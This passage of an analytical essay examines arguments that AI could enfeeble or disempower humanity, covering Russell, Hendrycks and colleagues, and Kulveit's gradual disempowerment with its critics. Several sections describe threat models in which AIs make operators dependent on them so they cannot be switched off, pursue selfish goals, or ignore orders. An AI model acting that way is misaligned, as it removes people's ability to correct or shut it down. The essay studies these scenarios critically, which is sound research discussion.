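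Wiblin found the picture of the shoelaces "interestingly patronizing". Russell replied that the comparison with parents is not the right one, because people are supposed to be in charge of the machines and are in some sense their parents. He knows of no model for this relationship in nature or human society. In the book he points out that people would keep the power to switch machines off, which children do not have over their parents. That power protects people against overbearing machines, but it also limits how much good a machine's refusal to help can do. A machine built on Russell's principles would let its owner switch it off, and would treat her decision as evidence that it had misjudged her.

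### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised two objections with Russell. He doubted that people would keep supervising machines, and expected an almost complete handover to them within a couple of generations because the practical benefits would be so large. He also expected curiosity to survive, since many people already learn things that are useless for their jobs, and AI systems could make education extremely entertaining.

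In reply to the point about curiosity, Russell said that nobody can describe human nature apart from the setting in which people live. Children who grow up in the wild do not speak, write poetry or study physics, so he regards scientific curiosity as a product of thousands of years of culture. Societies created rewards such as school grades and Nobel prizes because they needed competent people. Once that need disappears, he thinks, the system of rewards might decay very rapidly unless people act to preserve it.

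The example of wild children shows that curiosity depends on some kind of upbringing, but not that it depends on jobs. Wild children lack language and company as well as a practical reason to study, while Russell's cruise-ship passengers would have parents, friends and every book ever written. Chess is a closer comparison, because people still study it for pleasure even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess players are a self-selected minority with opponents at their own level, and a civilisation could have plenty of them without having anyone who understood its water supply. Wiblin may therefore be right that curiosity would survive, and Russell may still be right that it would not preserve the range of knowledge that necessity now does.

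Returning to the handover, Wiblin suggested that as people have less and less to add, they will eventually stop supervising, hope that the machines are good agents, and skip school and throw parties or do whatever is most fulfilling. Russell answered that what people find fulfilling depends heavily on their culture. He mentioned a ritual of dragging thorned ropes across the tongue, which he attributed to the Incas (the best-known depictions are Maya). He also cited Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which cloned people accept that they exist to supply organs. People can adapt to almost anything, so they could be content on the cruise ship and still have lost something.

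This reply answers the suggestion that fulfilled people have no problem, but it does not make the handover less likely. If Wiblin's forecast is correct, enfeeblement becomes more probable, and the reason to worry about it changes. While people still direct the machines, their ignorance is dangerous because they may direct the machines badly. A complete handover to reliable machines would largely remove that danger, and the remaining objection would be Russell's view that a human race without purpose would be a disaster in itself.

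He does not hold that view quite consistently. Earlier in the same interview, Russell discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AI systems called Minds run a civilisation for the benefit of its human members. He says it is unclear whether the humans have any actual power, but that this "might be fine". Perhaps he says this because Banks's humans, as Russell describes them, have lost influence without becoming helpless. If so, he objects to enfeeblement more than to disempowerment, and would accept a complete handover if people remained curious and capable.

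Russell told Wiblin that he was "totally not a professional thinker in this area" and had no solution. His most concrete suggestion is to make people better at interpersonal work, such as caring for children and old people. He expects useful human roles to be of this kind if machines take over most production. He argues that societies pay little for this work today because they have not done the research that would make people good at it. He estimates that a trillion dollars of research lies behind an orthopaedic surgeon's ability to mend a leg, and almost none behind a babysitter's work. If the problem is thirty years away, he thinks research and educational reform should start now. The proposal would give people a practical reason to learn, which he argues they will otherwise lack. It depends on people continuing to want human carers even if machines become better at the job.

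### Philosophers' objections on autonomy

Philosophers have criticised Russell for basing his account of beneficial machines on satisfying preferences. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, argues that this turns ethics into a technical exercise of prediction and optimisation. He thinks ethics has to ask what people's preferences should be, which he says Russell does only in the last few pages of his book. Tasioulas also argues that well-being consists largely in using one's own powers of reason, communication and social connection, and is not a state that people could receive passively, for instance from an antidepressant in the water supply. On this view, if automation removed much of the work through which people use these powers, a universal basic income would not make up for the loss unless art, friendship, play or religion could replace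 work.

Russell has a partial answer, because his imaginary films show whole lives and not only their results. A person could prefer the film in which she builds a boat to the one in which a robot delivers an identical boat, and a machine that respected her preferences would let her build it. As long as people want to take part in their own lives, Russell and Tasioulas can recommend the same machines. If people stop wanting to, Tasioulas can say that they are missing something central to human well-being, whereas under Russell's principles a machine would give them what they prefer.

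In *Humanity Compatible*, Ava Thomas Wright (2023) objects by drawing on Immanuel Kant's view that human dignity rests on the capacity to act for moral reasons. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear, although he knows it would be good for him overall. A machine designed to maximise preference satisfaction might decide that he "really" wanted the treatment, and then force or manipulate him into it. At best, it would treat him like a child who will not take her medicine. A Kantian machine would first respect his refusal and then help him overcome his fear. Wright fears that powerful preference-satisfying machines might in the long run help people become "happy animals".

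Wright's argument has mixed implications for enfeeblement. A machine that refuses to tie its owner's shoelaces also puts its estimate of her long-term good above her request. If it always respected her choice and tied them, after enough years she might be unable to do it herself. Respecting a person's choices and protecting her capacity to choose well can therefore require opposite actions. Withholding help differs from forcing treatment on someone, since the owner remains free to tie her own laces. But the difference shrinks as dependence grows, because a refusal leaves someone who has never learnt the skill with no good alternative.

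*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, based on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. An assistance game allows for uncertainty about a person's utility function, but it assumes that she has one. If ease and mastery are incommensurable, a person who watches Russell's two films might be unable to rank them and yet not be indifferent, and further observation would not reveal a ranking. Russell concedes, when he explains his first principle in *Human Compatible*, that stable preferences are an idealisation. A cautious designer could have the machine leave such choices to the person, which would suit Russell's aims, but the proof that waiting is best in the off-switch game assumes that every outcome has a value on a single scale.

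His scepticism about ethics makes these objections harder for him to answer. He told Wiblin that he does not believe in objective moral truth, yet he called a future without human purpose a disaster and wants to engineer preferences to avoid it. Since he cannot claim that autonomy is good regardless of what anyone thinks, he has to appeal to what people want. He can argue that people alive today care what their descendants will be like, and that his definition of preferences, which extends arbitrarily far into the future, includes this concern. That would justify acting now, while most people still want their grandchildren to be capable. But if the grandchildren grew up content to depend on machines, it would not justify overruling them, because the machines would then have to satisfy the grandchildren's preferences too.

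## The Center for AI Safety: enfeeblement as a result of competition

Russell expects people to hand their work to machines because effort is tiring. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks co-founded, adds competition as a reason, which applies even to people who enjoy effort. An organisation that keeps doing its own work may lose to rivals that have handed theirs to machines. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe much the same outcome in several texts but attribute it to different causes, and who could prevent it depends partly on the cause.

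### A hazard, a badly chosen goal and a race

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika named eight "speculative hazards" that might contribute to an existential catastrophe: enfeeblement, weaponised AI, misinformation that weakens public reasoning, AI that pursues a flawed measure of what people want, the lock-in of one group's values, abilities that emerge unplanned, deception, and power-seeking. Unlike deception and power-seeking, which are faults in an AI system, enfeeblement could result from systems that work perfectly.

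Enfeeblement fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's vocabulary awkwardly. They define a hazard as a source of danger and write the risk from it as hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope, where the signs only indicate that the terms interact. A population that cannot run its power grid is more vulnerable to a blackout and less able to cope with one, but its inability does not cause the blackout. On this reading, enfeeblement would increase the risk from the other seven hazards, which is close to Critch and Krueger's view of it as a risk factor. By calling it a hazard, Hendrycks and Mazeika imply that it does harm by itself, and their appendix says it could reduce human flourishing.

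A year later, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) traced enfeeblement to a goal that developers choose because it seems harmless. An AI that aims to be as helpful as possible might undermine its users' autonomy, just as one that aims to be a good companion might undermine their real relationships. He cited people who cannot find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate". The survey has no earlier group for comparison, so it cannot show a decline, and it does not show that spellcheckers caused the mistakes. Poor spelling is also weak evidence that people are less able to govern themselves, since someone who misspells "separate" may still understand how the courts work.

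Later that year, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted risks by cause into four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. They discuss enfeeblement under the AI race, as a result of companies automating the economy, so it can happen without anyone intending it, making a mistake or building a rogue AI. A careful developer cannot prevent it alone, because customers can go to a less careful one.

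Near its end, the *Overview* calls the loss of control and enfeeblement that could follow from rapid automation "an existential risk", which it defines as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. To support the claim that these effects could be permanent, it uses a fictional story in which people become so dependent on AI that reversing the process would be "intractable".

The Center has kept this arrangement since. Its *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced a textbook and an online course for people from many disciplines. The first chapter of the textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, keeps the same four categories. A later chapter puts evolutionary pressures among collective action problems, alongside game theory and conflict, and no section has enfeeblement in its title. In December 2025 the Center still mentioned enfeeblement on its website as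 a consequence of the corporate race, in one sentence and a picture caption. This brevity does no harm if the race is the cause, since whatever stops the race would also stop enfeeblement, but the classification leaves out part of the problem if people would become dependent without a race.

### The steps from competition to lost control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual slide rather than a coup. Their argument has six steps, and they support some much better than others.

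1. **Companies replace workers with AI.** AI agents can work all day, run as many copies and process information faster than people, so a company that refuses to use them would fare like a clothing maker with manual looms. The support is this comparison and a prediction from 1952 by the economist Wassily Leontief that machines would replace more and more workers. Mass unemployment had not followed in the seventy years before they cited him.
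2. **Society's problems become faster and more complex.** They offer no evidence for this when they discuss enfeeblement, but their pages on warfare describe the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes.
3. **People need more AI to manage those problems.** They assert that this may become the only feasible solution.
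4. **AI takes over nearly all intellectual work, and later physical work.** This extends the earlier steps into the future.
5. **People have little reason to learn.** The only source here is Russell's *Human Compatible*, which gives an argument and no measurements.
6. **Know-how disappears, and effective control goes with it.** They compare the result to the film *WALL-E*.

The best evidence in this part of the *Overview* is for a related claim, that competition makes companies careless about safety. Ford rushed out the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to match Airbus with the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal in 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands after the company cut spending on maintenance and staff training. Bhopal comes closest to enfeeblement, because the cuts had left workers less prepared for an emergency.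 But each case was the failure of a single company, and people elsewhere still knew how to build a safe car or run a chemical plant.

The third step is the weakest. After the Flash Crash the market recovered quickly, and US regulators slowed down machines that were too fast for people by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks. A country at war may not have that choice, since its enemy would not agree to a pause. But most of the economy does not face that constraint, and a government that can slow down automated trading could slow down machines elsewhere.

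In the 2022 appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that organisations may voluntarily cede control to keep up with a faster world, after which people become economically irrelevant and lose their reasons to learn. Disempowerment therefore comes first, while people are still capable. Enfeeblement then makes it harder to undo, because people no longer know how to do the work they gave up. The Center for AI Safety uses this point to answer the question of why people could not simply shut down a dangerous AI. If people no longer had the skills to run the energy grid themselves, it says, shutting the AI down might be impossible as well as disruptive.

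The same page considers the hope that people will stay useful as partners of AI. For a time, teams of humans and computers played better chess than computers alone, but better programs removed the advantage. This is reasonable evidence that such a partnership can be temporary. Yet chess players kept their skill even after they had nothing to add to the computer. Competition destroys skill only where competitors may use the machine, and chess players compete under rules that forbid its help, so they are still rewarded for playing well unaided.

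### Competition and convenience

Hendrycks and colleagues describe situations like the corporate race as game-theoretic dilemmas. In an invented example, two firms each decide whether to keep engineers who understand a network that both firms use. If both keep them, each firm earns 5. If only one dismisses its engineers, it earns 7 and its rival earns 1. If both dismiss them, nobody can repair the network properly and each earns 3. Whatever the other firm does, each earns more by dismissing its engineers, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. A penalty of 3 for having no engineers would make keeping them the better choice in either case, since 7 − 3 is less than 5 and 3 − 3 is less than 1. This illustrates why regulation is the natural remedy when competition is the cause.

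In the same passage, however, they say that people may give up functions to AI "out of convenience", which is a different motive. A woman who lets an AI assistant write all her letters might lose the ability to write, even though no rival forces her to use it. Neither the penalty on firms nor a treaty between governments would affect her.

Hendrycks tells a story that separates the two motives, although he uses it for another purpose. An imaginary laboratory called OpenMind builds beneficial AI, sells it at a reasonable price and dominates the market so completely that competition hardly matters. Hendrycks considers this far too optimistic to be likely. But even if it happened, OpenMind's products would be extremely helpful, and Hendrycks says that extremely helpful AI could enfeeble people.

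### How selection could favour dependence

Hendrycks also makes a longer-term argument, in which AI systems evolve much as living things do. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions for natural selection, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the ones that succeed. Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it spread at people's expense, whether or not it has any intentions.

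Dependence helps an AI spread because it makes people reluctant to remove it. Hendrycks argues that people are more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one that has become part of daily operations, so the embedded AI survives and developers build on it. An AI could gain this protection by making its operators rely on it for their success or basic needs. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an AI might help create a company or piece of infrastructure so complicated that only AIs can operate it.

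The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, makes the argument precise. If every copy keeps the trait of its original, the average value of a trait, z, changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of surviving copies each system leaves and w̄ is its average. A trait becomes more common when systems that have it leave more copies. Suppose half of a company's AI systems are easy to remove (z = 0) and half are entangled in its work (z = 1). In a round of budget cuts, managers cancel half of the easy ones and a tenth of the entangled ones. On average 0.7 of the systems survive, the covariance is 0.1, and the entangled share rises by 0.1 / 0.7, from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent. After a second round it is about 76 per cent. Every cancellation may be sensible, and no manager has chosen to make the company dependent.

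Selection for dependence is not automatically selection for enfeeblement, because a system can be hard to remove for reasons unrelated to its users' abilities, such as a long contract or data in a format that no other system can read. But it does work against products that keep people capable, since users who can manage without an assistant can cancel it more easily than users whose skills have faded. This adds to the commercial problem in Russell's proposal. An assistant that insists on practice could lose impatient customers at once and patient ones later, when they have learned to manage without it.

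Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks reaches extreme conclusions by verbal argument, although biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. The example above shows why a model matters. If managers worried about dependence and cancelled half of the entangled systems but only a tenth of the easy ones, the entangled share would fall to 36 per cent. Hendrycks writes that selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, and that only its intensity is in question. But the direction of selection for any particular trait is also uncertain, and depends on what buyers notice and penalise.

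*The Selfish Machine*, a reply in *Philosophical Studies*, develops this into an objection. Intelligent people who can plan ahead choose which AIs to keep, and they may choose docile and obedient ones, as farmers did with animals. Even a ruthless market might then not favour selfish AI. *The Selfish Machine* accepts Hendrycks's conclusion only if superintelligent AIs begin "going feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

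Hendrycks anticipates part of this, arguing that breeding out selfish traits could leave an AI less competitive, so other developers would keep building selfish ones. As evidence that good intentions give way under pressure, Hendrycks and colleagues cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and changed its structure to raise money, and Anthropic, which first focused on safety research and then decided it had to sell products. These cases show companies joining a race they had reservations about, but they don't show that customers prefer AI that deceives or harms them, and most customers have good reason not to.

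The comparison with farming is a better argument against AI rebellion than against human dependence on AI. People bred wheat and cattle to suit themselves, and now they could not live without agriculture. Buyers who select for docile, obedient and useful AI would be selecting for the helpfulness that Hendrycks thinks could enfeeble them. Foresight could counteract this only if buyers cared about their own future competence as well as how the AI behaves. If enfeeblement weakened their foresight, they would become worse at the careful selection the objection relies on.

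### *WALL-E* as an illustration

The 2022 paper and both 2023 papers illustrate enfeeblement with *WALL-E*, Pixar's 2008 film about people who live on a spaceship, too weak to walk, while robots bring them drinks. The passengers are a good example of enfeeblement, but competition does not cause it in the film. A single corporation has run everything on the ship, so no rival forces the passengers to automate. They stay away from Earth because the autopilot still follows a centuries-old order that was never updated.

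The passengers in *WALL-E* also recover. The captain asks the ship's computer about Earth, becomes curious, struggles to his feet and switches off the autopilot. The people then go home and start planting. A film cannot prove that real people would do the same, but this one is an odd illustration of a loss that is supposed to be permanent, particularly as the captain learns what he needs from a machine.

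Hendrycks and colleagues rule out this escape in their own story, "Autonomous Economy". People lose the capacity to govern themselves, and because AI companions require no compromise, they also lose the social skills needed to cooperate. Some people become convinced that certain AIs should have rights, so switching some AIs off is no longer realistic. Meanwhile, competition has made the AIs selfish, and eventually they pursue their goals without regard for human well-being. Enfeeblement explains why nobody can stop the catastrophe, but the AIs' behaviour causes it. If the AIs went on serving human interests, people would end up comfortable and dependent. The *Overview* says that such people would not be flourishing or in effective control, but it does not argue that their condition would be as bad as the catastrophe in the story.

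### Technical and political remedies

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose three kinds of technical research against enfeeblement. Work on moral decision-making would teach AI models to weigh goods such as autonomy, knowledge and the exercise of reason, and to predict how an action affects them over time. For example, a model might predict that studying makes someone less happy today but better off later. Work on value clarification would produce AI systems that do moral philosophy, so people can give AI better objectives. Work on power aversion would discourage models from gaining more power than they need and encourage them to keep humans in control.

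The first of these could help directly, since a model that cared about its user's reasoning could leave her some reasoning to do. Power aversion seems aimed at a different danger, that of AI seizing power. As dependence grows, organisations hand power to AI to save time, so power aversion would help only if the AI turned down work that its owners wanted it to take. Value clarification might even make enfeeblement worse, because deciding what is worth wanting is a large part of self-government, and Hendrycks and Mazeika hope for AI that can "write seminal philosophy papers". They also give this research their lowest rating for tractability.

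The paper ends with a questionnaire for safety researchers, which contains the main objection to the paper's own remedies. One question is whether a method trades off strongly against economic usefulness, because such a method is probably not viable unless firm regulations require it. An assistant that makes people practise clearly has this problem. Under another question, relying on expert supervision or human reliability counts against a method. This is sensible advice for an emergency shutdown system, but researchers who followed it everywhere would remove the need for skilled people in AI safety and give them one less reason to stay skilled.

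In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to reduce the risks of an AI race: safety regulation, records of training data, human oversight of important decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination and, eventually, public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like the physics laboratory CERN. Data records and cyberdefence have little to do with enfeeblement. Safety regulation would stop reckless companies from undercutting careful ones, but it might not prevent enfeeblement, because an assistant that never made a mistake could pass every safety test while its users lost their skills.

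Human oversight comes closer to addressing enfeeblement, because someone has to stay involved. But Hendrycks and colleagues justify it by saying that AI is inscrutable and not highly reliable, a reason that weakens as AI improves. Oversight, like Russell's off switch, also works only if the person in charge can recognise a bad decision, and an official who has approved correct recommendations for ten years might no longer be able to.

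International coordination would give schools and employers time to respond. In the Center for AI Safety's ideal scenario, years of testing and social adjustment separate one generation of AI from the next. Public control would remove much of the rivalry between companies, but a public service can be as convenient as a private one, so people could still come to depend on it. This happens in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", where people forget how to repair the Machine even though it has no competitors.

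The two sets of proposals would work better together. Technical research could produce an assistant that protects its users' abilities, and regulation could prevent rivals from winning customers with one that does not. However, the 2023 recommendations include no such rule. They concern the safety of AI systems and the speed of the race, while enfeeblement, as the papers define it, is a loss of human know-how.

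The *Overview* gives its most relevant rule in the chapter on rogue AIs, where it says that nobody should deploy AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure. The rule is meant to let people stop an AI that misbehaves, but it would also make a power company keep another way of running the grid. If that backup relied on engineers, they would have to stay competent. But the backup could also be a second AI system, and then the company would comply even if its engineers lost their skills.

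## Gradual disempowerment: lost leverage instead of lost skill

In the Center for AI Safety's account, competition leaves people unable to do the work they handed over to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, starts from the same competition but argues that people could lose their leverage even if they kept all their skills. Leverage here means the influence people have because economies, states and cultures need their work and cooperation.

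Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems. They call an economy or a government aligned to the extent that it gives people, individually or together, what they want. They do not claim that those wants are wise or that the institutions are just.

### The six claims

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
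2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
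5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit alignment is easy to see, as when a government loses an election or customers boycott a shop. Implicit alignment is harder to notice because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that closes its schools runs short of engineers, and a dictator who starves the population runs short of soldiers, so both have a reason to change course even if nobody votes or protests.

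### Workers and customers

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone wants her work. If AI did her job and theirs, the coffee might still reach the shop, but she would need some way to get it other than working for the money.

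If labour's share fell to 10 per cent, dividends and state benefits could still keep consumer spending at 70 per cent. Companies would still make things for people, but workers could no longer threaten to strike, and many households would depend on whoever paid the benefits. AI shopping assistants could also choose more of the products, which the spending figure wouldn't show. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want new statistics, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount of money these systems spend unsupervised.

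Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to the work that remained. With a calculator, for example, someone still had to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do that part too. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also meet minimum wage and safety standards for human workers, and these have few equivalents for AI.

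The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If the model is right, rising wages over the next few years would not count against the theory, and falling wages would be a late warning sign.

### Culture and government

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as spreading and competing somewhat like genes. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material to one another could remove that limit, because an ideology could then spread without human followers.

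Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, then adopted the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It is only partial evidence for the theory because, although models reproduced the pattern easily, it became famous through people's fascination with it.

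Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think this need helped to produce mass schooling and wider political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to educate its citizens or fear them.

The nearest real cases are rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other natural resources and need not bargain with taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens generally live far better than that but have little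 say in government. Norway fits the theory less well because it was a democracy long before it began pumping oil in 1971 and has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive a windfall, but Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and AI might reduce that need.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because the channels between institutions carry harmful influence as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape laws and public attitudes for decades. Correcting one institution can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but the state gains leverage over them and they have less over it.

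In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep shifting the solution from one institution to another. When he says workers will lose economic power, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state may stop caring, they appeal to culture and democracy, and when he raises culture, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but Kulveit argues that all three institutions would be under the same strain at once, so nobody can assume that one will be strong enough to support the others. That is a good reason to examine them together, but it does not show that they will all fail.

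The losses could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more art and reach more people than ever but remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

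Absolute disempowerment is harder to believe than relative disempowerment. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, one participant estimated that feeding all of humanity would cost around 1 per cent of GDP, a share that would fall as AI enlarged the economy. Another replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would cost closer to 100 per cent of today's GDP. Mass starvation would therefore require that nobody with resources be both willing and able to spend a small part of them on food. Relative disempowerment could happen without such indifference, and Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential in its own right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* agrees that people could remain numerous and prosperous after an existential catastrophe of this kind, but adds that dependence on AI need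 not lead to such a catastrophe.

### Skilled people whom nobody needs

Enfeeblement and lost leverage can occur separately, which gives four possible situations.

| | With leverage | Without leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | Screenwriters whose strike halts production because studios still need scripts | Handloom weavers who weave as well as ever after the factories have bought power looms |
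| **Unskilled** | Officials who cannot check an AI system's decisions but whose signatures the law still requires | A generation that never learned a trade and lives on payments from a state funded by AI companies |

The weavers, like the people in Samuel Butler's 1863 letter, would pass tests of unaided ability. An AI tutor that kept them in practice would not help, because they need a buyer. The officials have the opposite problem, since they can stop decisions but cannot tell which ones to stop.

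"Anticipatory disinvestment" connects the loss of skill to the loss of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues use the term for when people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Suppose a professional training costs a student $200,000 in fees and lost pay and then raises her earnings by $20,000 a year. Ignoring interest, she needs ten years of work to break even. If she expects AI to take over the profession eight years after she qualifies, she is $40,000 better off not training, even though no AI can do the job yet. When enough students reason this way, employers run short of staff and turn to AI sooner, which makes the forecast come true.

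Anticipatory disinvestment reverses the order in most accounts of enfeeblement, where people use a tool and then get worse at the task. *The enrichment paradox*, for instance, derives its collapse from three assumptions: that learning requires some existing ability, that it requires practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. None of them involves expectations. Anticipatory disinvestment could empty a profession while its current members remained excellent, and the loss would show up first in enrolment figures.

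When Kulveit and colleagues describe this cycle, they do not discuss how shortages push up pay, which works against it. If scarcity doubled the student's extra earnings to $40,000 a year, eight years of work would leave her $120,000 ahead, and she would enrol after all. Whether the cycle keeps reinforcing itself therefore depends on whether employers respond to a shortage by paying more or by waiting for the machine.

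### Earlier and parallel accounts

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge several predecessors. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had already discussed economic displacement in *ARCHES*, written with Andrew Critch. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell later described a similar "production web", which forms because companies automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies. Critch has given a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

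The best-known predecessor is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which has two parts. In one, machine learning makes society much better at getting "what we can measure", and things that are hard to measure slowly suffer. In the other, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, and a LessWrong commenter objected that this leaves out the sudden breakdown. In the comments on his post, Christiano stood by the prediction that military leaders might issue an order and find it ignored.

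He also said there that he was describing what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think trouble could arise even if each system does what it is told. Whether it could arise if every system were well aligned is a separate question.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, published a year earlier, is closer to gradual disempowerment. According to the philosopher Petr Jedlička's summary, the harms that add up in her scenario are manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Her account ends with a trigger and a collapse, but the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues needs neither. People could lose their last real influence while GDP was growing quickly and crime was falling, so a government watching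 for crises might see none.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Kulveit guessed that probably fewer than ten economists were taking the argument seriously in early 2025, so most of the detailed criticism has come from AI researchers. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may disappear but asks where the money would go instead. If AI systems cannot own property, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, they may have to spend nearly all of that income on computing, because anyone can make more copies and drive wages down. Governments could also tax AI income at more than half. Davidson concludes that a few people would become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power. Those few could ask truthful AI advisers what was going wrong and agree to stop it.

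He thinks a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as one in which power becomes extremely concentrated or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. He gives no calculation for this estimate.

Kulveit replied that owning something in name may not mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another participant objected that kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it, not through gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament again. On this reading, the history resembles an AI takeover. The example shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, which is enough to answer anyone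 who relies on legal ownership alone, but it does not show that present owners would give up control without a fight.

A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's public share offering, which the Associated Press reported in November 2026, has since weakened the example. Another participant also observed that such investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would favour well-connected investors, which supports Davidson's forecast.

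Whether their influence had passed to machines or to a handful of shareholders would make little difference to most people. The distinction matters more for the claim that gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity may not have permanently lost its potential if some humans still direct the future, however unjust the arrangement.

Much of this dispute is about whether keeping humans in charge sets companies back once or slows their growth every year. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal in size. If the group that keeps people in charge loses a tenth of its size once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share of the combined total falls permanently to 47 per cent. If instead it grows by 20 per cent a year while its rival grows by 25, its share falls to 23 per cent after thirty years and below 2 per cent after a hundred. A critic in the LessWrong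 discussion expected a one-time loss. Members of Kulveit's side expected cautious companies to lose ground repeatedly, since a company that waits hours for a human meeting would compete with one whose AI systems decide in seconds. Neither side has measured the loss, which will probably vary between, say, retail and warfare.

On culture, Davidson argues that people with money will go on choosing what to read and watch, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit answers that culture largely forms the preferences behind those choices. He points to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence political discussion in the United States and even, he says, what Elon Musk thinks. The example shows that influence does not always follow wealth, but not that such influence would move power permanently to AI, especially if people own the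 AI systems producing the culture.

A simpler objection appears in the comments on Kulveit's reply to critics. Modern economies already support many people who produce little or nothing, so people can evidently survive without being economically useful. One answer is that people who do produce care about relatives who cannot. Pensioners, for example, have children with jobs and votes, and that protection would weaken if nobody had a job. Another commenter mentioned Belarus, where mass protests against Alexander Lukashenko's "election" did not sway the rulers. Both answers are plausible, but they concern different dangers: that people may lose the means to help one another, and that governments may no longer need to listen to them.

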